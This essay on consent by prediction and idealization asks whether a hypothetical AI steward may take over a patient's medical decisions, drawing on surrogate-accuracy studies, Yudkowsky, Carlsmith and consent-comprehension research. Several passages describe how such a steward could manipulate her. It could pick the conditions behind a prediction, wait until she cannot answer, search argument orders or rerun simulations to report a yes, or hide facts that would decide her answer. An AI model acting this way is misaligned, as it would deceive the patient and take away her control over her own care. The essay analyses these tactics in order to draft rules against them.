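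So hypothetical consent can protect nonalienation when it reflects deep commitments like hers, but it can't give people sovereignty. Enoch imagines a dictatorship whose policies fit the deep commitments of everyone it governs. Its subjects may not be alienated from those policies, but they have no say in them.

Someone building a predictor would also have to decide whether it should predict a person's answer or their deep commitments. Enoch describes a Christian Scientist who is as devout as any other but who would give in when facing death and ask for a blood transfusion. Enoch isn't sure what doctors should do if this man arrives unconscious. A prediction of his answer would support giving the transfusion, while a prediction of his deep commitments would count against it, even if both were perfectly accurate.

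### A predictor that is never wrong

Suppose the steward always predicts correctly whether Ana would say yes if asked. It proposes to stop asking, since the questions take up her time and her answers give it no new information.

Dworkin conceded that if a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, this helps to justify giving him one. The man has "lost nothing by not being consulted", because he would have consented. The same seems true of Ana, but she is in the next room and can be asked, whereas the bleeding man could not. If the steward goes ahead without asking her, it makes a decision that was hers to make, even if she would have decided the same way. Similarly, a town whose pollsters could forecast every election perfectly would still have a reason to hold elections, because without them the pollsters would be choosing the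 mayor instead of the voters.

The steward's forecast also covers only what Ana would reply if asked, which doesn't establish that she agrees to the steward acting without asking. Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly let you borrow a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. A steward that predicted Ana perfectly would also predict her resentment at not being asked.

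Asking Ana matters even if she would get the same treatment either way, because she controls her treatment only if the steward's conduct depends on her reply. If the steward acts on forecasts, her treatment depends on its policy of following them, and she couldn't stop it from dropping that policy. Asking also matters to someone who cares only about results, because no one but the steward is in a position to know that its forecasts are perfect. The obvious way to check them is to ask Ana, and a steward that stops asking whenever it is confident also stops producing the evidence that would expose a mistake.

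### How accurately relatives and machines predict patients' choices

Medicine has relied on predicted choices for decades, because many patients can't speak for themselves when a decision is needed. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people leave no written instructions. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then decides. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should follow that decision. Researchers can measure a prediction's accuracy only on the factual question.

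Researchers usually test surrogates' predictions with patients who can still answer. A patient states what she would want in an imagined situation, such as resuscitation during a long coma, and her surrogate independently guesses her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize a review of 16 such studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than relatives assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that physicians did even worse than surrogates.

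Agreement varies widely. In the studies collected by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, it ranges from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one 1997 study, accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. A 1994 study in the same collection linked earlier discussion with a marked rise in accuracy, so talking may sometimes help. *I Wish I Knew*, which covers older couples, is more pessimistic and argues that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know.

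A high overall score can also hide poor predictions for patients who disagree with the majority. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered treatments for an imagined stroke, and the surrogates matched the patients in 76.5% of answers. On some questions, though, most patients gave the same answer, and surrogates rarely identified those who answered differently.

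| Choice offered | Agreement | Patients making the less common choice | Of these, how many the surrogate predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 5 (no treatment) | 1 |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 19 (the procedure) | 2 |
| The drug or a standard randomized trial | 74% | 43 (the trial) | 9 |

In the first scenario, someone who guessed "drug" for every patient would have been right 195 times out of 200, while the surrogates were right 192 times. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, given how often each side says yes. Here kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. A drafter should care more about kappa than about average accuracy, because a consent requirement exists largely for people who would refuse, and the surrogates identified only one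 of the five who would have refused the drug.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested whether a simple rule could match the surrogates. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. On scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. They suspect that both scores were higher than 68% because these scenarios were easier. The rule ignores everything personal about the patient, so it can only succeed because many people want the same thing.

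In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor". *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that they wanted large surveys to record people's treatment preferences alongside their age, education, religion, attitudes and experiences, so that a statistical model could estimate what a patient with similar traits would choose. Critics objected that even an accurate estimate might fail to respect the patient, since it needn't draw on her own values.

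The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used machine learning and survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. The best accuracy was 70.6%, so that model was wrong for about three people in ten.

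Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, favour a more ambitious design. They would further train a large language model on one patient's emails, health records, interviews or questionnaires. By April 2026 they had not completed and formally tested a prototype. They are encouraged by a study outside medicine in which a model personalized with interview data predicted people's attitudes and values with a reported accuracy of about 85%. But *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* reports five systematic distortions in language models that simulate particular individuals.

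Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the personalized predictor. If the patient's data contain relevant evidence of her wishes, people can read it directly and in context. Otherwise, the model will produce something plausible that rests at best on what similar people want. An example from Earp and colleagues fits her argument. Their imagined model cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live unable to communicate. An ordinary search could have found that email. Marchegiani probably overstates the dilemma, since a model might combine hundreds of scattered, individually indecisive remarks that no relative would have time to read. But the relatives would then also struggle to check the model's conclusion.

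Patients care about who decides as well as what gets decided. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites several studies in which most patients wanted their loved ones to make decisions for them. The researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. Many of them thought surrogates should still decide how to use it, and some feared it might be used to deny patients expensive care. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen.

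Even a good prediction can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. A model trained on data about Ana from last year might predict a yes that she would no longer give.

All these tests compare predictions with what people say when asked. Earp and colleagues explain why researchers can't do much better. Nobody can ask a patient who has lost capacity, she may die before she recovers, and if she does recover, her illness may have changed what she wants. Ana can answer today, so none of these obstacles applies to her. The surrogate studies also mostly concern life-sustaining treatment, and a good record at predicting choices about ventilators would be little evidence of whether she would permanently give up control of her medical decisions.

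### How the steward could misuse a good forecast

If the rule accepted predicted consent, the steward could truthfully report that Ana would agree to its authority if she had read the statistics on missed doses. It could leave out that she would refuse if she had also read how often stewards overlook side effects. The condition used for the prediction hardly matters if she would agree under every condition that anyone could reasonably propose. But if she would agree under some and refuse under others, whoever chooses the condition can determine which answer is reported.

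The condition in the transfusion case is harder to abuse because it removes only what stops the patient from answering. Dworkin thinks the bleeding man's imagined agreement still counts if the man later converts to a religion that condemns transfusions, since it reflects his will when the doctor had to act. The rule should likewise require the steward's prediction to describe Ana as she was when she could last answer, not a fully informed or perfectly rational version of her.

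A steward could also avoid asking a tired patient for consent because her answer is "known", and present this as a kindness. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues that inferred preferences must not replace a patient's own current account while she can take part. It also reports a warning from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish.

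An exception for patients who can't answer would give the steward a reason to wait until Ana is one of them. Before her knee operation, the steward knows that the surgeon may find damage that calls for a much larger repair. It could ask her about this the evening before, but it waits until she is under anaesthetic and then offers the surgeon a prediction. The exception would apply only because the steward didn't ask her while she could still answer.

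Enoch's idea of depth could become an excuse for overriding a spoken no. Ana refuses an injection. The steward objects that she is merely afraid of needles, wishes she weren't, and would accept the injection if she were calm. All of this may be true, and Enoch isn't certain that doctors must always accept a conscious patient's refusal when it comes only from such a fear. But he also suggests that we may not want the state to diagnose which of its citizens' commitments are deep. We have even more reason to deny the steward that job, because it would gain authority over Ana each time it classified one of her refusals as shallow.

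Enoch is stricter about sex than about transfusions, partly because transfusions serve the patient's own good. He holds that no ending to the sentence "she said no, but she would have consented if ..." makes sex permissible. The steward, however, seeks permanent authority over what happens to Ana's body, which goes far beyond one transfusion, so a drafter has good reason to apply the stricter standard.

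It matters that the man at the bridge is restrained only briefly. Otherwise, our wanting to hold him back while he resists might suggest that this requirement is too strict. Once the interpreter arrives, he can hear about the danger and decide for himself, so nobody has to guess any longer. The steward could likewise lock Ana's pill dispenser just long enough to warn her that two drugs will react badly.

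Predicted refusals need a limit too, or the steward could let another surgeon's offer lapse on the ground that Ana would have turned it down. The amended rule keeps its earlier paragraphs and adds:

*A prediction of what Ana would say is neither her consent nor her refusal. If she cannot answer and a treatment cannot wait, the steward may give its prediction, with the evidence behind it, to the person who decides for her. The prediction must describe what she would have said with the knowledge and values she had when she could last answer. It does not count if the steward could have asked her in time, and it cannot outweigh a decision she has made. The steward may hold her back from a serious danger only for as long as it takes to tell her about it. No prediction can give the steward authority over her decisions.*

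This treats a forecast as evidence for somebody else's decision, which is how Earp and colleagues mostly expect hospitals to use their predictor. While she is well, Ana can choose who will decide for her and say whether that person should see the steward's forecasts. Earp and colleagues also pass on a suggestion that would let a predictor draft her advance instructions, which she could correct and approve before she needed them. Her approval would then be actual consent, but she would have to read the draft, and the steward would have written it.

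## Decide whether an idealized self may answer

The rule now requires any prediction of Ana's answer to use the knowledge and values she had when she could last answer. The steward could object that this binds her to her mistakes. Suppose Ana refuses a heart drug because she misread its leaflet. An Ana who had read it correctly would accept the drug, so the steward proposes to use that Ana's answer instead.

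The proposal has some appeal because what people want is often based on mistakes. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) describes a thirsty person who wants to drink what is in a glass until he learns it is poison, and an onlooker who wants to see a man hanged until he learns the man is the defence lawyer. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. In each case the better-informed desire seems better.

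An idealization might also correct faults other than ignorance. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes a man who is about to buy a $10,000 piano but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Another man must cut off his own hand to escape from under a boulder and can't bear to do it, though he would want himself to if he could step back and think calmly. A woman is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realized she only wanted to impress a friend.

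Someone has to decide which of these people's attitudes to keep, because they don't simply lack a fact about how to get what they want. This choice matters a lot for Ana. If she misread the leaflet, the steward can correct her belief and leave her values alone. But if she refuses because she hates taking pills, an "improved" Ana who doesn't mind them wants different things than she does.

### Railton's adviser, Yudkowsky's extrapolation and Estlund's duty

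Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) defines what is good for a person by what an idealized version of that person would advise. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means to ends. He calls the result A+. On his definition, A's good depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. It doesn't depend on what A+ wants for himself, because his needs are different. For example, A+ wants no more information because he already has it all.

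In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized self, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

Railton's theory doesn't permit anyone to force Lonnie to drink water. In Railton's view, facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the water good for him, and the same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink it. Lonnie-Plus's wishes are only evidence of what is good for Lonnie. Likewise, a perfect Ana-Plus would show what is good for Ana, but we have already granted for the sake of argument that the steward knows this, and it didn't settle who should decide.

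In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed idealizing the whole human species. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B. Some corrections go beyond supplying missing facts. Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition.

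Humankind's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, so far as their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky meant it as the initial goal of a superintelligent AI, which would use it to work out what kind of AI, if any, humanity wants. It is a proposal for directing a machine, not an account of how one person gives another permission. (He also warned readers that he might scrap the whole idea the following year.)

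Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. It has "spread" if the person's answer is unpredictable. It has "muddle" if she contradicts herself, like someone who wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. It is short if she would readily agree once someone explained the result, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible.

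When humans deal with one another, Yudkowsky would allow only short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He wants different precautions for machines, because he doesn't think a genie would help Fred if it explained why a wish was dangerous but granted it anyway when he insisted. But a genie that refused would only be withholding something Fred asked for, whereas the steward wants to intervene on Ana.

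The political philosopher David Estlund relies on duty rather than improvement. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, he notes that people who think authority requires consent also accept that some consent is null, such as coerced consent. He argues that a refusal can be null too. If a person would be wrong to refuse an authority, her refusal has no effect, and she is under that authority just as if she had agreed. He calls this normative consent. On Estlund's view, if an usher is directing people out of a burning theatre, a man who wrongly refuses to accept her directions may still have to follow them.

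*Normative consent and authority* considers the objection that nobody can wrongly refuse a request that nobody has made. Its reply appeals to cases where no one asked, but refusing would have been wrong if someone had. If this reply works, a person can come under an authority that never asked her for anything.

Normative consent depends on whether Ana ought to agree, not on whether an idealized version of her would. She might have a duty to agree even if no version of her, however well informed, would do so. A fully informed Ana might also agree to something that the real Ana has a right to refuse.

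Hagemeier (2022), in *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, argues that nullifying a refusal doesn't establish authority. When coercion voids a yes, the parties return to where they were before the yes was given. Voiding a no would seem to have the same effect, so the act would still lack permission. Edmundson (2011) argues that Estlund's theory has too few of the virtues of ordinary consent to justify political obligation.

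The difficulty with medical care is simpler, because a person's refusal of something done to their own body can be wrong and still block it. A man who has promised his sister a kidney may do wrong if he backs out on the morning of the operation, but no surgeon may take the kidney from him. So even if Ana owed it to her children to look after her health, that duty would not permit the steward to run her medical care. If it did, the steward could override each of her refusals just by building a moral case against it.

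### Could one adviser take in everything and still speak for Ana?

The informed adviser may not be coherent, even as a guide to what is good for Ana. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices such as whether to live a religious or a secular life, or a life in the arts or in business. The person would come to value some of what her chosen life contains, so her values would depend partly on her choice. A fully informed adviser is meant to solve this problem by appreciating both lives.

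In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) explains why she thinks this fails. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathize with her friends to fully understand how they feel about it. But if she lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

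Rosati also doubts that the adviser could prefer one life to another. A person choosing between licorice and peach ice cream has the same tastes whichever she eats. But a person choosing whether to live attentively and sympathetically or with "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating each life takes a different sort of person, so an adviser who appreciated both would have to take on whichever personality each life required. Rosati thinks she would then have no personality of her own with which to prefer one life to the other.

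Ana's choice is partly of this kind. If she hands her medical decisions to the steward, she may become someone who rarely thinks about her body and enjoys not having to. If she keeps them, she may become watchful and take pride in managing her own illness. Either version of her could sincerely say that she had chosen well.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he writes that the limitations this approach removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, suppose the adviser lives through Ana's possible lives one after another. By the third, she is comparing it with the first two, so she doesn't learn what it is like for someone who has known no other life. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she can't compare them at the end unless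 all the memories return, and a woman who remembers fifty lives has little in common with Ana.

Railton raised a related worry that giving someone the information needed to find out his interests may change his psychology, and with it the interests being measured. He compared this with ordinary surveys, where asking people about their preferences tends to affect what they report. He thought this called for caution, but not for giving up the idea that people have such interests.

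Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He also thinks it is an empirical question whether people would care what their advisers wanted. Beaulieu replies to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her empathetic adviser's advice appeals to something she cares about.

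Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments work only against an adviser who knows everything about the person's options. They might not apply to an adviser who knew only as much as the person herself could learn. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Limiting the adviser's knowledge in this way seems the best answer to Rosati's objections, but it also makes the adviser largely unnecessary for Ana, because the steward can wait until she is calm, tell her what it knows and ask her.

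### Who chooses the improvements?

Even a modest idealization requires someone to decide what counts as an improvement. Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose only goal, making paperclips, is written in one place in its code. An engineer could make the robot much cleverer and then check that its goal had not changed. People's beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, with no one place where their values are written, and the idealization is supposed to work out what those values are. Nobody can check whether it has preserved them, because on the view Carlsmith criticizes, people's values are whatever the idealization produces.

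A being with full information would be nothing like the original person, so giving someone full information isn't a neutral way to idealize them. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of tiny mirrors computing something it can't explain to him. Carlsmith himself would feel safer choosing a world of happy puppies. Information also doesn't resolve conflicts between desires. If Ana wants both a long life and a life away from hospitals, she can't work out how much of one to give up for the other just by learning every fact about hospitals.

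Alternatively, Ana could be idealized only in ways she now endorses, which would at least give her some say. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the original decision, and her view may vary with the weather or what she had for breakfast. Treating her present view as final would also mean that she could not be wrong about how to reflect, yet she might favour a method only until she saw that it would make her abandon something she cherished.

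It doesn't help to ask which procedure Ana would endorse after being idealized, because, as Carlsmith argues, almost any procedure can pass that test. Someone who brainwashed Ana into adoring stewards could easily also make her believe that she finally saw things clearly.

The drafter can't fix this by requiring the steward to be truthful. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. His idealized self will be an egoist that sees the book as a revelation if it reads the book, but may remain an altruist that sees it as brainwashing if it doesn't. Whoever writes the reading list decides which self answers, and the steward could truthfully call either one well read.

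### Ten considerations and 3,628,800 orders

The order of the reading list matters too. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met someone else first, he might now value different things. An idealized person's development could also depend on such accidents.

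Railton hoped to predict what a fully informed person would want by adding up many small changes in belief, each with a fairly clear effect. He noted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he admitted was a big "if".

To see how much depends on it, suppose that ten considerations bear on the steward's request. Five favour it, five count against it, and all have equal weight. An idealized Ana has to hear all ten, which she can do in

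10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 3,628,800 orders.

If Ana added up the considerations, she would end undecided in every order. But suppose she makes up her mind as soon as one side is three considerations ahead, and doesn't change it after that. There are 252 ways to arrange five "fors" and five "againsts", and each arrangement covers 5! × 5! = 14,400 orders. The "fors" get three ahead in 45 arrangements, the "againsts" in another 45, and neither side in the remaining 162. So Ana says yes in 648,000 orders, says no in 648,000 and stays undecided in 2,332,800.

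If an AI may choose the order in which Ana hears the considerations, it needs only one order that leads her to say yes, and here 648,000 do. It can get a yes by opening with any three of the favourable considerations. It could then truthfully report that a fully informed Ana agreed after hearing every argument on both sides.

Even very rare successes would be enough. Suppose that each order had only a one-in-a-million chance of ending in yes, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them did would be

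1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,628,800 ≈ 97%.

These numbers depend on invented assumptions, and if Ana has a settled view, perhaps no order would change it. But a simulated Ana is much easier to exploit than the real one. The real Ana hears the case once and remembers it, so the steward can't start again when she says no, but the steward can rerun a simulation millions of times and report only the run it likes. If it had to pick the order at random, it could no longer search for one that suits it, but Ana's answer would depend on luck, as the child's did when the babysitter tossed a coin.

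### Counting only what reasonable idealizations agree on

A defender of idealization could stop looking for a single correct procedure. Carlsmith allows that all the sensible procedures may converge, so that the order and the details don't matter. Even if they don't converge, they may agree on a lot. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to spend its resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him, whatever else those selves disagree about. Many ideas are useful despite having vague edges. For example, some people really are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes.

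Under this approach, an idealized yes would count only if every reasonable idealization led to it. The steward could then no longer get a yes by searching among the orders for one that produces it, because a single contrary result would rule it out. In the example with ten considerations, this approach would lead to the correct conclusion that Ana has no settled answer.

The approach depends on who decides what is reasonable, since the steward could dismiss each dissenting Ana as biased or badly informed until all the remaining ones agreed. An independent reviewer could reduce this risk by fixing the list of procedures before anyone saw the results. But if the steward's model of Ana produced all the versions, they would share its errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. The versions would also tend to agree on questions nobody needs to ask. Every reasonable Ana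 would refuse to drink bleach, but they might well disagree about whether to give up control of her care.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests "little baby steps", in which each slightly improved self approves the next. The commenter finds this useful when the first improvements are obvious, but concedes that even simple steps involve value judgments. Early steps can also change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. As with Ana's ten small permissions, a series of acceptable steps can end somewhere she would never have agreed to go, and here the actual Ana would need to approve only the first step.

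Yudkowsky suggested that his extrapolation should require stronger grounds to act on a yes than on a no. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same text, he withdrew this as a rule for the initial design because he feared it would create too much inertia and make the programmers' first attempt hard to replace.

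Inertia is less of a problem in Ana's case, because without a yes she keeps the authority she already has. Still, a no from her idealized self shouldn't be final either. If it were, the steward could use it to cancel her actual yes to a doctor the steward disliked. The steward should instead tell her what the objection is and let her decide.

### What an idealized self may do

If an idealization changes only a few facts, the steward can usually tell Ana those facts and see whether she agrees. If it changes a lot, she can't tell whether the result still speaks for her. So as long as Ana can answer, an idealized self is either unnecessary or untrustworthy as a substitute. It can be useful as an adviser, which is how Carlsmith ends up treating his own idealized selves. One of his friends worried about having an idealized self like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith writes that "Your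 counterfactual self does not bind you," and thinks the friend could simply reject such a self.

Enoch borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron between using consent to show that a person's will is engaged and using it to show that she has good reasons. Idealized consent mostly shows that she has good reasons.

| | Whose will is engaged | What evidence settles the matter | Whether a refusal can block the act | How to meet it in letter only |
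|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consent | Ana's | Her answer, and the conditions under which she gave it | Yes, even if the refusal is badly informed | Ask on a day when she can hardly refuse |
| Hypothetical consent | Nobody's, though the prediction may reflect Ana's values | Her past words and choices, and the accuracy of the prediction | Yes, unless the stated condition sets the refusal aside, as when she lacks a fact | Choose a condition that yields a yes, or wait until she can't answer |
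| Idealized consent | Nobody's, since the improved Ana is imaginary | An argument about which improvements count, then a prediction that nobody can fully check | Often not, because the idealizer can blame the refusal on ignorance, fear or haste | Choose the improvements, or their order, to end in yes |

Each row gives the steward more to choose than the one before. The drafter should therefore insist on actual consent while Ana can answer, and let the steward report the other two only as advice. The amended rule keeps its earlier paragraphs and adds:

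*No improved version of Ana can consent for her or cancel her refusal, and neither can a claim that she ought to agree. The steward may tell her what it thinks she would choose if she knew more, had more time or felt calmer. It must say what changes it assumed and whether other reasonable assumptions would lead to a different answer. If she lacks a fact, it must tell her the fact. If she needs time or calm, it must wait. The decision is then hers.*

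Under this rule, Ana will sometimes refuse a treatment that a wiser Ana would have taken. The rule also requires the steward to inform her, which the steward could technically do by giving her forty accurate pages that she doesn't understand.

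## Check that the person understands

The rule requires the steward to inform Ana and to check her comprehension. Without the check, forty accurate pages would satisfy it. But the rule doesn't specify who writes the questions or what score counts as a pass. To inform Ana properly, somebody has to choose what she needs to know, explain it and test whether she understood. If she didn't, they have to explain it again or stop seeking her consent. The steward could go through all of these steps and still leave Ana ignorant of most of what matters.

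### Which facts the steward must tell her

Doctors cannot tell patients everything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for choosing what to disclose. Under the professional standard, doctors tell patients what doctors customarily tell them. Courts in the United States, England and Wales now rely on this standard much less, because doctors have no agreed custom and judges think patients should decide what is relevant to them. The reasonable person standard requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would want to know. The individual standard requires them to disclose whatever the particular patient would want to know given her own values, however odd.

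Suppose Ana sings in a choir, and a drug occasionally makes people hoarse. Most doctors might not mention this and most patients might not care, but under the individual standard her doctor must tell her. Human doctors often don't know their patients well enough to meet that standard, but the steward knows Ana well enough. However, if it left out the hoarseness and claimed it had expected her not to care, outsiders would find this hard to disprove. The drafter should therefore start with what a reasonable person would want to know, which other people can check, and add whatever matters to Ana. The professional standard doesn't help, because the stewards themselves would set any customs about what they disclose.

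Some facts would reverse a person's decision. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (Taylor, 2024) calls these "deal-breakers" and borrows an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis. Courtney won't store anything that a dictator has owned, and the skis once belonged to Stalin. A disclosure list written for a reasonable person might omit who owned the skis, but Courtney's answer depends on it. The steward predicts Ana's answers, so it can work out her deal-breakers, perhaps before she knows them herself. An honest steward would tell her those facts first, but the same predictions could help it choose which facts to hide if it were dishonest.

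Even an ordinary researcher who wants people to consent has some reason to tell them less. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites a 1998 review in which people given more information and more time to think tended to consent less often.

Saying less can also help people understand. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave 334 American adults one of three forms describing the same stroke-prevention trial and asked them to imagine joining it. People who read the original 21-page form answered 65.7% of 14 questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for a 14-page version in simpler language and 69.3% for a three-page summary. The summary's language was equally simple, so it probably scored lower than the 14-page version because it left out too much. Some shortening can therefore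 be good practice, which gives the steward a respectable excuse for leaving information out.

Doctors also have a recognized excuse for withholding some risks. Patients sometimes develop a symptom because they expect it (the nocebo effect). The encyclopedia reports that most philosophers who discuss the problem would withhold certain information if the effect would be severe and unavoidable. The steward could stretch this excuse to cover much more by deciding that bad news in general is bad for Ana. The drafter should limit it to side effects, since telling Ana who will make her medical decisions doesn't lead her to expect a symptom.

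### How much people understand of what they sign

In *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch offered 543 students the chance to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Three quarters of them skipped its privacy policy by clicking a "quick join" option. All the students saw the terms of service, which they read for an average of 51 seconds, and 93% agreed to them. The terms let the company share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers. As payment, users also agreed to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network, according to Sovern in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that 98% of the students missed these clauses. Older people did little better in a follow-up with 500 people aged 50 and over, described in Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers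 agreed to social network terms of service*. Most of them accepted terms that obliged them to provide a kidney or an eyeball.

A comprehension check prevents uninformed consent only if failing it has consequences. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents read the app's privacy policy in one of six formats, then took a six-question quiz with a pass mark of five. Among those who saw plain text, the median reading time was ten seconds and 17.4% passed. In three of the formats, parents could consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who failed did so, compared with 96.9% of those who passed.

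Patients in clinical trials have more at stake than these parents, and they can usually ask questions. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of patients and guardians asked to join real trials.

| What people had to understand | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
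| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the trial | 69.6% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The use of a placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomization, in which chance decides who gets which treatment | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% of participants could name at least one risk. These averages are rough because the studies differed so much. Tam and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that people may already understand as much as they ever will. They also say their analysis may have been too weak to detect a small improvement.

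People are also poor judges of their own understanding. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviews 14 studies that tested patients with questionnaires. In one, 51.4% of patients with rheumatic diseases rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. In the experiment by Emanuel and colleagues, 95.2% of readers felt well informed, although they got more than a quarter of the answers wrong on average. So Ana's assurance that she understands the proposal is weak evidence that she does.

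### Whether a fair chance to understand is enough

If valid consent requires understanding, about half the people in randomized trials may never have validly consented. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska come close to accepting this and consider current practice ethically questionable. Other writers think the requirement is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient who gets a simple explanation of her treatment and could follow it, but doesn't try. It is hard to blame her doctor for her ignorance. Sreenivasan argues that researchers meet their obligation by giving people the opportunity to make an informed choice, whether or not they take it. Millum and Bromwich think it is enough for researchers to avoid fraud. *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* argues for dropping the requirement that people understand in emergencies such as a dangerous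 labour, and notes that researchers often just recite the consent form.

A doctor doesn't need to describe an operation to a patient who specializes in it, whether disclosure is meant to ensure understanding or to prevent fraud, because she already understands the operation and would be hard to defraud about it. The two sides disagree about a patient who misunderstands an honest explanation. Those who think consent requires only a fair chance to understand need some other basis for the doctor's duty to explain again.

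Keren and Lev take a position between these two. As the encyclopedia reports it, a patient's consent can be valid despite poor comprehension if she knows she understands poorly and withholds judgement accordingly. Ana might think, "I can't follow these statistics, but I'll take the drug." She would be aware of her ignorance, unlike the rheumatology patients who overrated their understanding.

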